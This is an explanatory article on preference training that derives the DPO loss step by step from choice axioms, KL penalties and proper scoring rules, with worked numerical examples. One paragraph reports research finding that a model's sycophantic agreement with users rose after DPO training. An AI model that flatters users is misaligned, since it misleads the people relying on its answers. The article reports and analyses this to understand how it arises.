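# Deriving DPO-style losses from first principles: scoring rules, choice axioms and assumptions about raters

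## Preference training and what it means to derive a loss

Preference training is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. By then the model has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing, and it has usually also learned to imitate examples of good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Comparisons help because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook on these methods, that this is far easier than producing a good answer oneself.

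Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is one of the standard methods for preference training. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model does on each comparison. Developers often choose a loss because models trained with it do well on tests, but DPO's loss follows from assumptions about how people choose, together with a theory of which losses reward accurate probabilities.

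### Preference pairs

In the basic set-up, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. The form of the question varies. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties because it has an even number of steps. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, has offered a "tie" button.

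Most of this detail is lost before training. Anthropic's researchers, like others, reduced the eight-point answers to a binary signal. Each comparison becomes a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A rater who slightly preferred A and a rater who thought B was dreadful produce the same record. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that response to the other, and both may be wrong.

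The rater can be a person or an AI model. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now come from a strong AI model that picks winners and losers among other models' outputs. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, and developers rarely publish them.

### Rewards, and a penalty for straying

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before preference training, and the training discourages the new policy from moving far from it. A reward is a number that represents how good a response to a prompt is.

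Raters supply choices, and rewards are numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The model gives the choice probability, meaning the probability that a rater picks A over B, as

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

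The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, so two responses with equal rewards are each picked 50% of the time. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the rater picks A about 73% of the time. Against a third response C with reward 0, the difference is 2 and the rater picks A about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to all three rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only differences.

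The older method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the Bradley-Terry formula to infer rewards from raters' choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first carry out supervised fine-tuning. They then sample pairs of responses from the resulting model, have raters compare them, and fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model, through the formula, assigns to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one unit below.

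In the last phase, reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Left to itself this would go wrong. The reward model is only trustworthy on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases its scores will wander off into text where the scores mean little. The policy may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The policy then maximises

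average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β is a positive constant that sets how much straying costs.

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, and a given prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

with the sum running over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy gives 50% each. A policy that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). Swapping the roles of the two policies gives 0.22, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

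In the same toy case, suppose A has reward 1, B has reward 0 and β is 1. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. One that always answers A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31. The 80:20 policy scores 0.61. The best policy chooses A about 73% of the time and scores 0.62. With a smaller β, the best policy would choose A more often.

### What DPO does differently

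That 73% is the figure the Bradley-Terry model gave earlier for a reward difference of 1, and DPO depends on this agreement. The reference policy gave A and B even odds. The optimal policy favours A at odds of about 2.7 to 1, which are also the odds at which a Bradley-Terry rater picks A. When β is 1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty always multiplies the reference policy's odds by the rater's odds. Other values of β only rescale the change in log-odds. So anyone who has the optimal policy and the reference policy can work out how often the rater would choose A without knowing the rewards.

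DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to the choices instead of fitting a reward model to them and then training a policy against it. For each preference pair, it computes the probability of the observed choice implied by the current policy. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as it is when fitting a reward model. Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. Because DPO needs no separate reward model and the policy does not have to generate text during training, it saves a good deal of computation and effort. It still makes all the assumptions of RLHF, including the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty, but combines them in one formula.

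DPO remains in wide use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model has trained on, describes modern recipes as typically involving supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses them in that order. For the "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, the developers took 200,000 prompts and paired a response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a much weaker model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. They labelled the strong model's response "chosen" without having a human or AI rater compare the two. They had found that further training their own model to imitate the strong model's responses made it worse, but training it on the contrast between strong and weak responses made it better.

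This uses DPO's loss without DPO's assumptions about raters. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, is closer to the theory in one respect. During training, the current policy generates two responses, a separate model estimates the probability that each would win, and the loss weights both outcomes by those probabilities. The loss therefore uses the choice probability explicitly, whereas an ordinary preference pair gives only a single yes-or-no draw from it. The probability is still an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how well the separate model represents the people it stands in for.

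### Deriving a loss from first principles

Researchers can choose a loss by trying several and keeping the one with the best test results. This works often enough, but the results give no reason to expect the same ranking with other data or another model. Deriving a loss from first principles means stating axioms, which are conditions that seem reasonable before any training, and proving that a loss satisfying them must have a certain form. If the trained model then performs poorly, researchers can examine each axiom as a possible cause.

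The derivation of DPO starts from two kinds of assumptions, neither of which involves benchmark results. Some restrict how the probability of picking A over B can relate to the probabilities for other pairs, and enough of these together imply the Bradley-Terry formula. Others require the loss to reward accurate probabilities.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Montpellier, is the most ambitious version of this programme. They argue that DPO uses only a tiny part of the freedom its foundations allow, and they replace the Bradley-Terry model with a weaker set of axioms under which a rater may also decline to choose. The result is a very large family of losses that includes DPO. Their framework also covers modifications that other researchers had already adopted. For instance, some variants of DPO require the chosen response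 to beat the rejected one by a fixed amount. Zhou and colleagues say this requirement had no formal justification, and they provide one. A derivation that comes after the practice can still be correct, but it raises the question of which losses the axioms would have ruled out.

### Three meanings of "normative"

Zhou and colleagues call their foundations normative, which in philosophy usually means concerned with how things ought to be. In the literature on preference training, the word covers at least three different claims, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

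One claim is that a loss should reward accurate probabilities. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. If a rater picks A over B 70% of the time, the logarithmic loss that DPO uses has an expected value of 0.61 for a model that assigns A 70%, and 0.76 for one that assigns it 90%. A loss equal to one minus the probability assigned to the rater's choice is not proper. Its expected value is 0.42 at 70% but only 0.30 at 100%, so the model does best by overstating the probability. Zhou and colleagues value properness because it "encourages guessing the ground truth". The "ought" here applies only to the probabilities a model reports, not to what the raters prefer or why.

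Another claim is that the axioms describe how a coherent chooser would behave. This tradition goes back to decision theorists such as the statistician Leonard Savage, whose work also underlies the theory of proper losses. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain that he saw two uses for axioms. The first is empirical, where the axioms predict what people do and are judged by how well the predictions fit. The second is normative, where they guide people in the way logic does, so that someone who accepts the axioms should accept what follows from them and change any choice that conflicts with it. Savage himself corrected his reaction to a well-known puzzle, Allais's paradox, when he found that the reaction violated his axioms.

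In preference training, nobody goes back to raters to point out that their choices conflict. The labels go into the loss unchanged, and the Bradley-Terry formula is used to describe how they arose. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, she must pick A over C about 88% of the time, or the formula is wrong about her. So although the axioms began as rules for how people should choose, the derivation needs them to describe how the people (or models) who produced the data did choose.

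The remaining claim is about what a model ought to be trained towards. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) keep this separate from the mathematics in their Stanford textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Their first chapter covers models of choice and their axioms, and they don't ask whose preferences matter, which they call a normative question, until the sixth. Lambert adds a difficulty that goes back to David Hume, that an "ought" does not follow from facts alone, including facts about what people choose. He also notes that "value" in RLHF papers sometimes means an estimate of future reward and sometimes a moral principle.

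One of the three claims can hold while another fails. A rater might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The logarithmic loss is still proper, so accurate predictions still minimize it on average, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes consistency and can't produce those predictions. Each 70% preference would need a positive difference in reward, and the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

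No theorem about proper losses or consistent choice rules out sycophancy. A perfectly consistent rater might consistently prefer flattery, and a model that learned her preferences exactly would flatter. A related problem occurs with real data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. The rate was lower after training on pairs assessed by an AI judge than after training on the strong-against-weak pairs, which suggests that the data is at least part of the cause.

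Zhou and colleagues do not claim otherwise, writing that "a normative theory can only deliver on its premises". They suggest shifting attention from the shape of the loss to the effects of its underlying assumptions, but leave that work to others. That leaves the questions of what exactly follows from the axioms and whether raters satisfy them. The first requires proof, and small calculations can test each step. The second depends on how people, and the models that now often replace them, behave when they compare two answers.

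## The derivation of DPO, line by line

The 2023 derivation by Rafailov and colleagues has five lines, and we can check all five with one small invented example. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1.

### Line 1: the objective

For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise

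Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the sum runs over all responses y. This is the RLHF objective again, with the average written as a sum. A policy that stays at the reference pays no penalty and scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.30. One that always answers A scores 0.31, as it did in the two-response case, and the best policy again lies somewhere in between.

This line assumes a single reward r(x, y) that depends only on the prompt and the response. The reward therefore can't represent differences between raters, and a response has the same reward whatever raters compare it with.

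### Line 2: the optimal policy

The probabilities must add up to one. The standard way to maximise something under such a constraint is to subtract a multiple of the constraint, here μ × (Σ π(y|x) − 1), and look for the point where every derivative is zero. The unknown number μ is the Lagrange multiplier. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response gives

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β − μ = 0.

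The last two terms are the same for every response. Solving for π(y|x) therefore gives the reference probability, times exp(r(x, y)/β), times a constant, and the constant has to be whatever makes the total one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

In the example, the reweighted values are 1.359, 0.300 and 0.074. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 1.733, gives an optimal policy of about 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. This policy has an average reward of 0.742 and a penalty of 0.192, so its score is 0.550.

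Probabilities also can't be negative, but that constraint never matters here, because the derivative grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) carries the constraint through the whole calculation, for KL and for several other penalties. Rafailov and colleagues avoid multipliers altogether. They rearrange the objective, which for any policy π comes to

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

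Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The rearranged form also shows exactly how far any other policy falls below the optimum. The reference policy's divergence from π* is 0.25, so its score is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, which matches the value given earlier.

This step assumes a KL penalty. A different penalty changes the form of the optimum, and *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a general formula in which some responses can have a probability of exactly zero. In the example, replacing KL with half the chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ π_ref × (π/π_ref − 1)², changes the optimal probabilities of A, B and C to 0.8125, 0.1875 and 0. The reward gap between A and B then equals a difference of ratios, instead of the difference of log-ratios that KL gives.

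### Line 3: from the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms in line 2 and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The three log-ratios in the example are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Adding log Z, which is 0.550, to each gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens each. Each term also contains the reward, which is what the developers were trying to find out. But Z(x) does not depend on the response y, so it shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount.

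This line requires the reference policy to have full support, meaning that it gives every response a probability above zero. If the reference policy gave C zero probability, the optimal policy would too, so the ratio would be 0/0 and C's reward could not be recovered from the policy. Language models give some probability to every sequence of tokens, so the condition holds in theory. This helps less in practice, because a response with a probability of 10^−50 will hardly ever appear in a comparison.

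### Line 4: from rewards to choices

Write σ for the logistic function, so that the Bradley-Terry model makes the choice probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Substituting line 3 for each reward puts β log Z(x) into both, and the subtraction removes it:

p(A over B) = σ(β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))) = σ(βΔ).

Here Δ is the margin, the log-ratio for A minus the log-ratio for B. In the example it is 0.450 − (−0.550) = 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, the same probability that the rewards give directly. Both responses must belong to the same prompt, because Z depends on the prompt and would not cancel if the prompts had different values of Z.

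The line assumes the logistic link, but Z(x) cancels for any link function that uses only the difference in reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the loss for a class of these functions, including the normal curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used for paired comparisons. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, raters pick A 84% of the time under the normal curve and 73% under the logistic. Rafailov and colleagues also extend the cancellation to full rankings, using the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices from the responses that remain.

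With a single reward and a logistic link, the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must therefore pick A over C 88% of the time. Suppose they instead pick A over C 80% of the time. Such raters are neither irrational nor inconsistent in the ordinary sense, but no three rewards reproduce their choices. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit predicts 69%, 69% and 84%, which is wrong for every pair. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies this kind of failure, in which the log-odds are not a difference of scores. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that DPO assumes a single global scoring function.

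### Line 5: the loss

If each label is an independent draw from its choice probability, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, where π* stood then gives the DPO loss:

loss = −average of log σ(βΔ),

Δ = log(π_θ(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π_θ(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)).

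The logarithm is a choice too, since other losses also reward accurate probabilities. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. For comparisons of A with B, the optimal policy lowers the average loss to 0.582, which is the minimum because the raters pick B 27% of the time. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has exactly one minimum if the reference policy and the procedure that samples responses for comparison both have full support.

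This last line uses two assumptions. The first, that labels are independent, is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the plain sum over pairs, which *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes as −Σ log σ(…), with one term per label. One of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments violates it. For each opening of a film review, they sampled four continuations and used a sentiment classifier's scores to label all six pairs. Six independent labels could come out in 64 ways, but scores that rank four continuations allow only 24 of these, so some labels follow from the others. Such dependence need not move the minimum when data are unlimited, but it does mean that the data hold less information than the number of pairs suggests.

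The other is realisability, which means the model being trained must be able to represent π* exactly. Lines 1 to 4 concern the best of all possible policies, and a neural network replaces it only here. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the link between reward and policy for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. A language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so changing the probability of one response usually changes those of others.

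### The gradient

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one pair the gradient is

−β × σ(−βΔ) × [∇ log π_θ(chosen|x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected|x)].

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βΔ) sets the size of the step. It is the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite choice, so pairs that the policy ranks more wrongly get more weight. With β = 1, the weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.73 at a margin of −1, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. The reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight.

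The weights also explain why training can settle at the optimum. In the example, raters pick A over B 73.1% of the time, and at the optimum each of those labels pushes towards A with a weight of 0.269. The other 26.9% of labels each push towards B with a weight of 0.731. The average push in each direction is therefore 0.731 × 0.269, and the two cancel.

Rafailov and colleagues tried training without the weight, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On summaries of forum posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. Their main text gives the correct gradient, but their appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside the logistic function, which would put the most weight on pairs that the policy already ranks well. Lambert's textbook derives the gradient with the responses in the right order.

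In the example, we treat the log-probabilities as three free numbers, which the policy rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If we start from the reference and take a step of size 1 on a pair where A beat B, A's number rises by 0.5 and B's falls by 0.5, which brings their margin to its correct value of 1. C's number doesn't change, so its probability drops only through the rescaling, from 0.20 to 0.17. That is still far above the optimal 0.042, and only comparisons that include C can push it lower.

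### Rewards that differ by a prompt-only term

Adding 5 to every reward in the example multiplies Z by e^5, which cancels the change in line 2, so the optimal policy remains 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The choice probabilities don't change either. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the result about policies to a wider family of penalties, again provided that the reference has full support.

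This ambiguity lets DPO do without Z. The method can't recover the raters' actual rewards, but it doesn't need to. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, and a policy trained with DPO represents that one. In the example, its values are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Because the shift differs from prompt to prompt, these implicit rewards can only rank responses to the same prompt. For example, if a poem has an implicit reward of 0.45 and a proof written for a different prompt has 0.20, that isn't evidence that raters would think the poem better.

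### What β stands for

Multiplying the rewards is another matter. Doubling them raises the choice probability for A over B from 73% to 88%, unless the raters also become noisier. Kruzhilov makes the noise explicit by writing the choice probability as σ((r(A) − r(B))/s), where a large s means that raters choose almost at random. He writes λ for the strength of the KL penalty in line 1. By line 3 the reward gap is then λΔ, and the choice probability becomes

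σ((λ/s) × Δ).

So the β in DPO's loss is λ/s, the strength of the penalty divided by the noisiness of the raters. Most presentations set s to 1 without comment, which makes β look like the strength of the penalty alone. The loss contains only the ratio, so more preference data can't separate the two. A β of 0.1 could mean λ = 0.1 and s = 1, or a penalty ten times as strong and raters ten times as noisy, with the same loss and trained policy in both cases.

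In practice developers pick β before training instead of estimating it. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. If the policy can take any form, β can't be identified from the raters' choices, because they determine only the product βΔ. The choices in the example fit a β of 1, with a margin of 1 between A and B and a policy that answers A 78% of the time. They fit a β of 0.1 equally well, with a margin of 10 and a policy that answers A 99.997% of the time. The derivation doesn't determine how far the model should move in response to a 73% preference, so the developer has to decide.

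Using one β for a whole dataset also treats every comparison as equally reliable. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes a separate β for each pair, based on the kind of preference the pair expresses and how reliable its label is.

In practice, β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small β can keep the policy close to the reference, although according to the derivation a smaller β should let it move further. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia, with 14 values of β, plain gradient descent and a fixed step-size setting. The KL divergence per token was 0.04 at a β of 0.0005, peaked at about 1.00 at 0.0025, and fell to 0.01 at 0.3. At the smallest β, the gradients were too weak to move the policy far.

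Such differences may not show in the loss, which also depends only on βΔ. On another dataset, two runs with different β and step sizes had nearly identical validation losses, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference as the other. Their win rates on a standard benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. These results come from plain gradient descent. Most developers use adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step and largely mask the effect of β on step size when β is in its usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. As a remedy, Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which doesn't move the minimum. He doesn't claim that this produces better models than a well-tuned DPO run.

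### The assumptions together

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind DPO: the Bradley-Terry model, a policy with enough capacity, no shift between the training data and the preferences of interest, and a fixed and reasonable reference. The Bradley-Terry model combines two assumptions, that raters have a single reward and that a logistic link turns reward differences into choice probabilities. Raters whose choices follow the normal curve satisfy only the first. Zhou and colleagues use this separation to replace the logistic link, and they also replace the KL penalty and the log loss. The separate assumptions enter the derivation as follows.

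| Assumption | Where it enters | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Line 1 | No set of rewards reproduces the raters' choices |
| KL penalty | Line 2 | The reward gap no longer equals βΔ |
| Full support | Line 3 | The policy holds no information about the rewards of responses that the reference rules out |
| Logistic link | Line 4 | The policy matches the wrong reward gaps |
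| Independent labels | Line 5 | The data hold less information than the number of pairs suggests |
| Realisability | Line 5 | The lowest loss the model can reach may belong to a policy that is not the best one available under line 1 |

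## Why the log loss and the KL penalty: proper losses

The derivation of DPO assumes a KL penalty in line 2 and a log loss in line 5. Nothing about raters requires either choice. A developer could subtract a different penalty, or score the policy's implied choice probabilities with squared error, and still have a formula to train with. The main argument for KL and the log loss comes from the theory of proper losses, and it supports some parts of the DPO formula better than others.

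### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Savage's 1971 theory addresses how to find out what probability a person assigns to an event. We can pay her an amount that depends on the probability she states and on whether the event happens. Savage studied which payment rules make it in her interest to state what she believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) places his work in a decade when researchers were developing such rules to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

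Write p for the true probability that a rater picks A over B, and q for the stated one. The loss is ℓ₁(q) if the rater picks A and ℓ₀(q) if she picks B, so its expected value is

L(p, q) = p × ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p) × ℓ₀(q).

In this notation, a loss is proper if, for every p, no q has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other q has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

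The table shows the log loss, absolute error (one minus the probability given to the rater's choice) and squared error for raters who pick A 70% of the time. The first two losses were compared earlier, and squared error is new here.

| Stated probability of A | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
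| 1.0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The slope of the expected log loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. In DPO the stated probability q is σ(βΔ), which approaches 1 only as the margin Δ grows without limit. Training on absolute error would therefore keep widening the margin between A and B, even though raters pick B 30% of the time.

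A loss can be proper without being strictly proper. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, explain that any decision problem produces a proper loss, which is the loss from taking the action that would be best if the stated probabilities were right. Suppose the decision is whether to bet on A or B, a lost bet gives a loss of 1, and A's true probability is 0.7. Any stated probability of A above 0.5 leads to a bet on A, which has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.3. A model trained on this loss could therefore end up stating 0.7 or 0.99.

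Squared error, however, is also strictly proper, so properness does not explain why DPO uses the log loss for choices. The usual reason is that minimising the total log loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, as Dawid (2006) points out in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*. That estimate uses the labels efficiently when the model is correct and there is plenty of data. Parry and colleagues note that other proper losses also typically lead to the right answer as data accumulate and may be more robust, though they are not necessarily as efficient.

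### Curves, tangents and Bregman divergences

For a fixed q, the expected loss L(p, q) is a straight line in p that runs from ℓ₀(q) at p = 0 to ℓ₁(q) at p = 1. The curve H(p) = L(p, p) is the expected loss of someone who states the true probability. If the loss is proper, the line for q touches this curve at p = q and never goes below it. Every line is therefore a tangent to the curve, and the curve is concave.

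The construction also works in reverse, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains with a tangent line. For any concave curve, the tangent at q gives the losses for a forecast of q. Its height at p = 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the loss if it doesn't. For example, the curve p(1 − p) has height 0.21 and slope −0.4 at p = 0.7, so the tangent there has height 0.09 at p = 1 and 0.49 at p = 0. These are (1 − 0.7)² and 0.7², the squared errors for the two outcomes.

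The excess loss from stating q when the truth is p is the gap between tangent and curve at p. If we turn the curve upside down and write φ for −H, which is convex, the gap is

D_φ(p ‖ q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − (p − q) × φ′(q).

This is the Bregman divergence of φ. With more than two outcomes, p and q become lists of probabilities and the last term becomes a sum over outcomes. For squared error the divergence is (p − q)², so stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 adds 0.04 to the expected loss, as in the table. For the log loss, φ(p) is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the divergence is KL. Stating 0.9 then adds 0.154, the KL divergence of a 70:30 distribution from a 90:10 one. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) gives the general result that the excess expected loss of any proper loss is a Bregman divergence.

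*Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts that John McCarthy had asserted in 1956, before Savage's paper, that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", omitting the proofs. Savage also characterised the losses that elicit an average. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that this result covers yes-or-no probabilities too, because the probability of an event is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

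### Two proper losses in one formula

DPO uses this theory twice. The loss on choices scores the probability that the policy implies for two possible outcomes, A wins or B wins. For the KL penalty, each possible response to the prompt is an outcome. The penalty measures the extra log loss from predicting the new policy's responses with the reference policy's probabilities instead of its own.

In the three-response example, predicting the optimal policy's responses with its own probabilities gives an expected log loss of 0.628, while using the reference's probabilities gives 0.820. The difference, 0.192, is the KL penalty on the optimal policy.

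Zhou and colleagues let a developer choose the proper loss for the penalty separately from the one for the choices. In their account, DPO is the special case that uses the log loss for both.

### The argument from the next round of training

Theorem 4.1 of *DPO Unchained* gives a reason to derive the penalty from a proper loss. Developers may train in rounds, using the policy from one round as the reference for the next. Zhou and colleagues require the policy just learned to be "the best initialization" for the next round, whatever rewards that round uses. They express this with a general function Q(π ‖ π′) of a policy π and a reference π′, and require that, for each π, Q be lowest when π′ = π. The penalty is the amount by which Q exceeds that lowest value.

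The requirement is that Q is proper. The theorem then implies that Q equals K(π) + D_φ(π ‖ π′), where K depends only on the policy π and D_φ is a Bregman divergence. Subtracting the lowest value removes K, so the penalty is a Bregman divergence. The function φ is the negative of the lowest expected loss under some proper loss over responses. If that loss is the log loss, the penalty is the KL divergence.

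Requiring the penalty to be zero when the policy equals the reference policy is reasonable but very weak, because any measure of difference that is zero when two policies agree and positive otherwise meets this condition. Examples include half the chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ π_ref × (π/π_ref − 1)², KL with its arguments swapped, and the sum of the absolute differences in probability. None of these is a Bregman divergence of the kind in the theorem.

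The theorem also depends on a second condition, that the loss is an expectation over outcomes, Σ pᵢ × ℓᵢ(q), where each ℓᵢ depends only on the stated distribution q. Savage's setting meets this condition. Zhou and colleagues don't include it in their definition of a proper loss, but they introduce it just afterwards as "an appealing form", and their proof relies on it.

Dawid lists a property that makes the condition easy to check. For any two references q and q₀, the difference D(p ‖ q) − D(p ‖ q₀) must be a linear function of p, plus a constant. For KL, the difference is Σ pᵢ log(q₀ᵢ/qᵢ), which is linear. For half the chi-squared divergence, it is ½ Σ pᵢ²(1/qᵢ − 1/q₀ᵢ), which is quadratic. For example, with two responses A and B, q at 50:50 and q₀ at 80:20, the chi-squared difference is 0.375 for a policy that always answers A and −1.5 for one that always answers B. If the difference were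 linear, its value for a policy that gives each answer half the time would be the average, −0.563, but it is −0.281. The KL difference is 0.470 and −0.916 for the first two policies and −0.223 for the third, which is their average.

Savage's problem has a good reason for this condition: whoever scores the forecast sees only the outcome, not the true probabilities, so the loss has to depend on the outcome. But a developer who sets a penalty can compute the probability that either policy gives to any response. Ease of estimation doesn't favour KL either. Using responses sampled from the policy, she can estimate KL by averaging log(π/π_ref), or half the chi-squared divergence by averaging π/π_ref, subtracting 1 and halving the result. Wanting to train in rounds is no reason to prefer either divergence, so I don't think the argument establishes that the penalty should be a Bregman divergence.

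Zhou and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't cover some methods, including the penalties in *Beyond Reverse KL* and a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that uses the chi-squared divergence. They call this an open problem, and observe that the chi-squared divergence approximates KL when the policies are close. If the policy splits 55:45 between two answers and the reference splits 50:50, KL and half the chi-squared divergence are both about 0.005. But if the policy gives one answer half the time and the reference gives it only 1% of the time, KL is 1.61 and half the chi-squared divergence is 12.13. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages responses that are rare under the reference much more strongly than KL does.

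### Penalties outside the theory that still work

An f-divergence has the form Σ π_ref × f(π/π_ref), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL corresponds to f(u) = u log u and half the chi-squared divergence to f(u) = ½(u − 1)². Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, partly building on *Beyond Reverse KL*, shows that DPO's central cancellation survives with many such penalties. He maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the divergence, and the optimal policy satisfies

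r(x, y) = β × f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x).

The term λ(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels just as β log Z(x) did with KL.

We can test this on the three-response example with f(u) = −log u, which gives KL with its arguments swapped. The optimal policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.746, 0.180 and 0.075. Since f′(u) = −1/u, its value for each response is minus the reference probability divided by the policy's, or −0.671, −1.671 and −2.671. These values differ by exactly 1 from one response to the next, as the rewards do, although this penalty fails Dawid's test.

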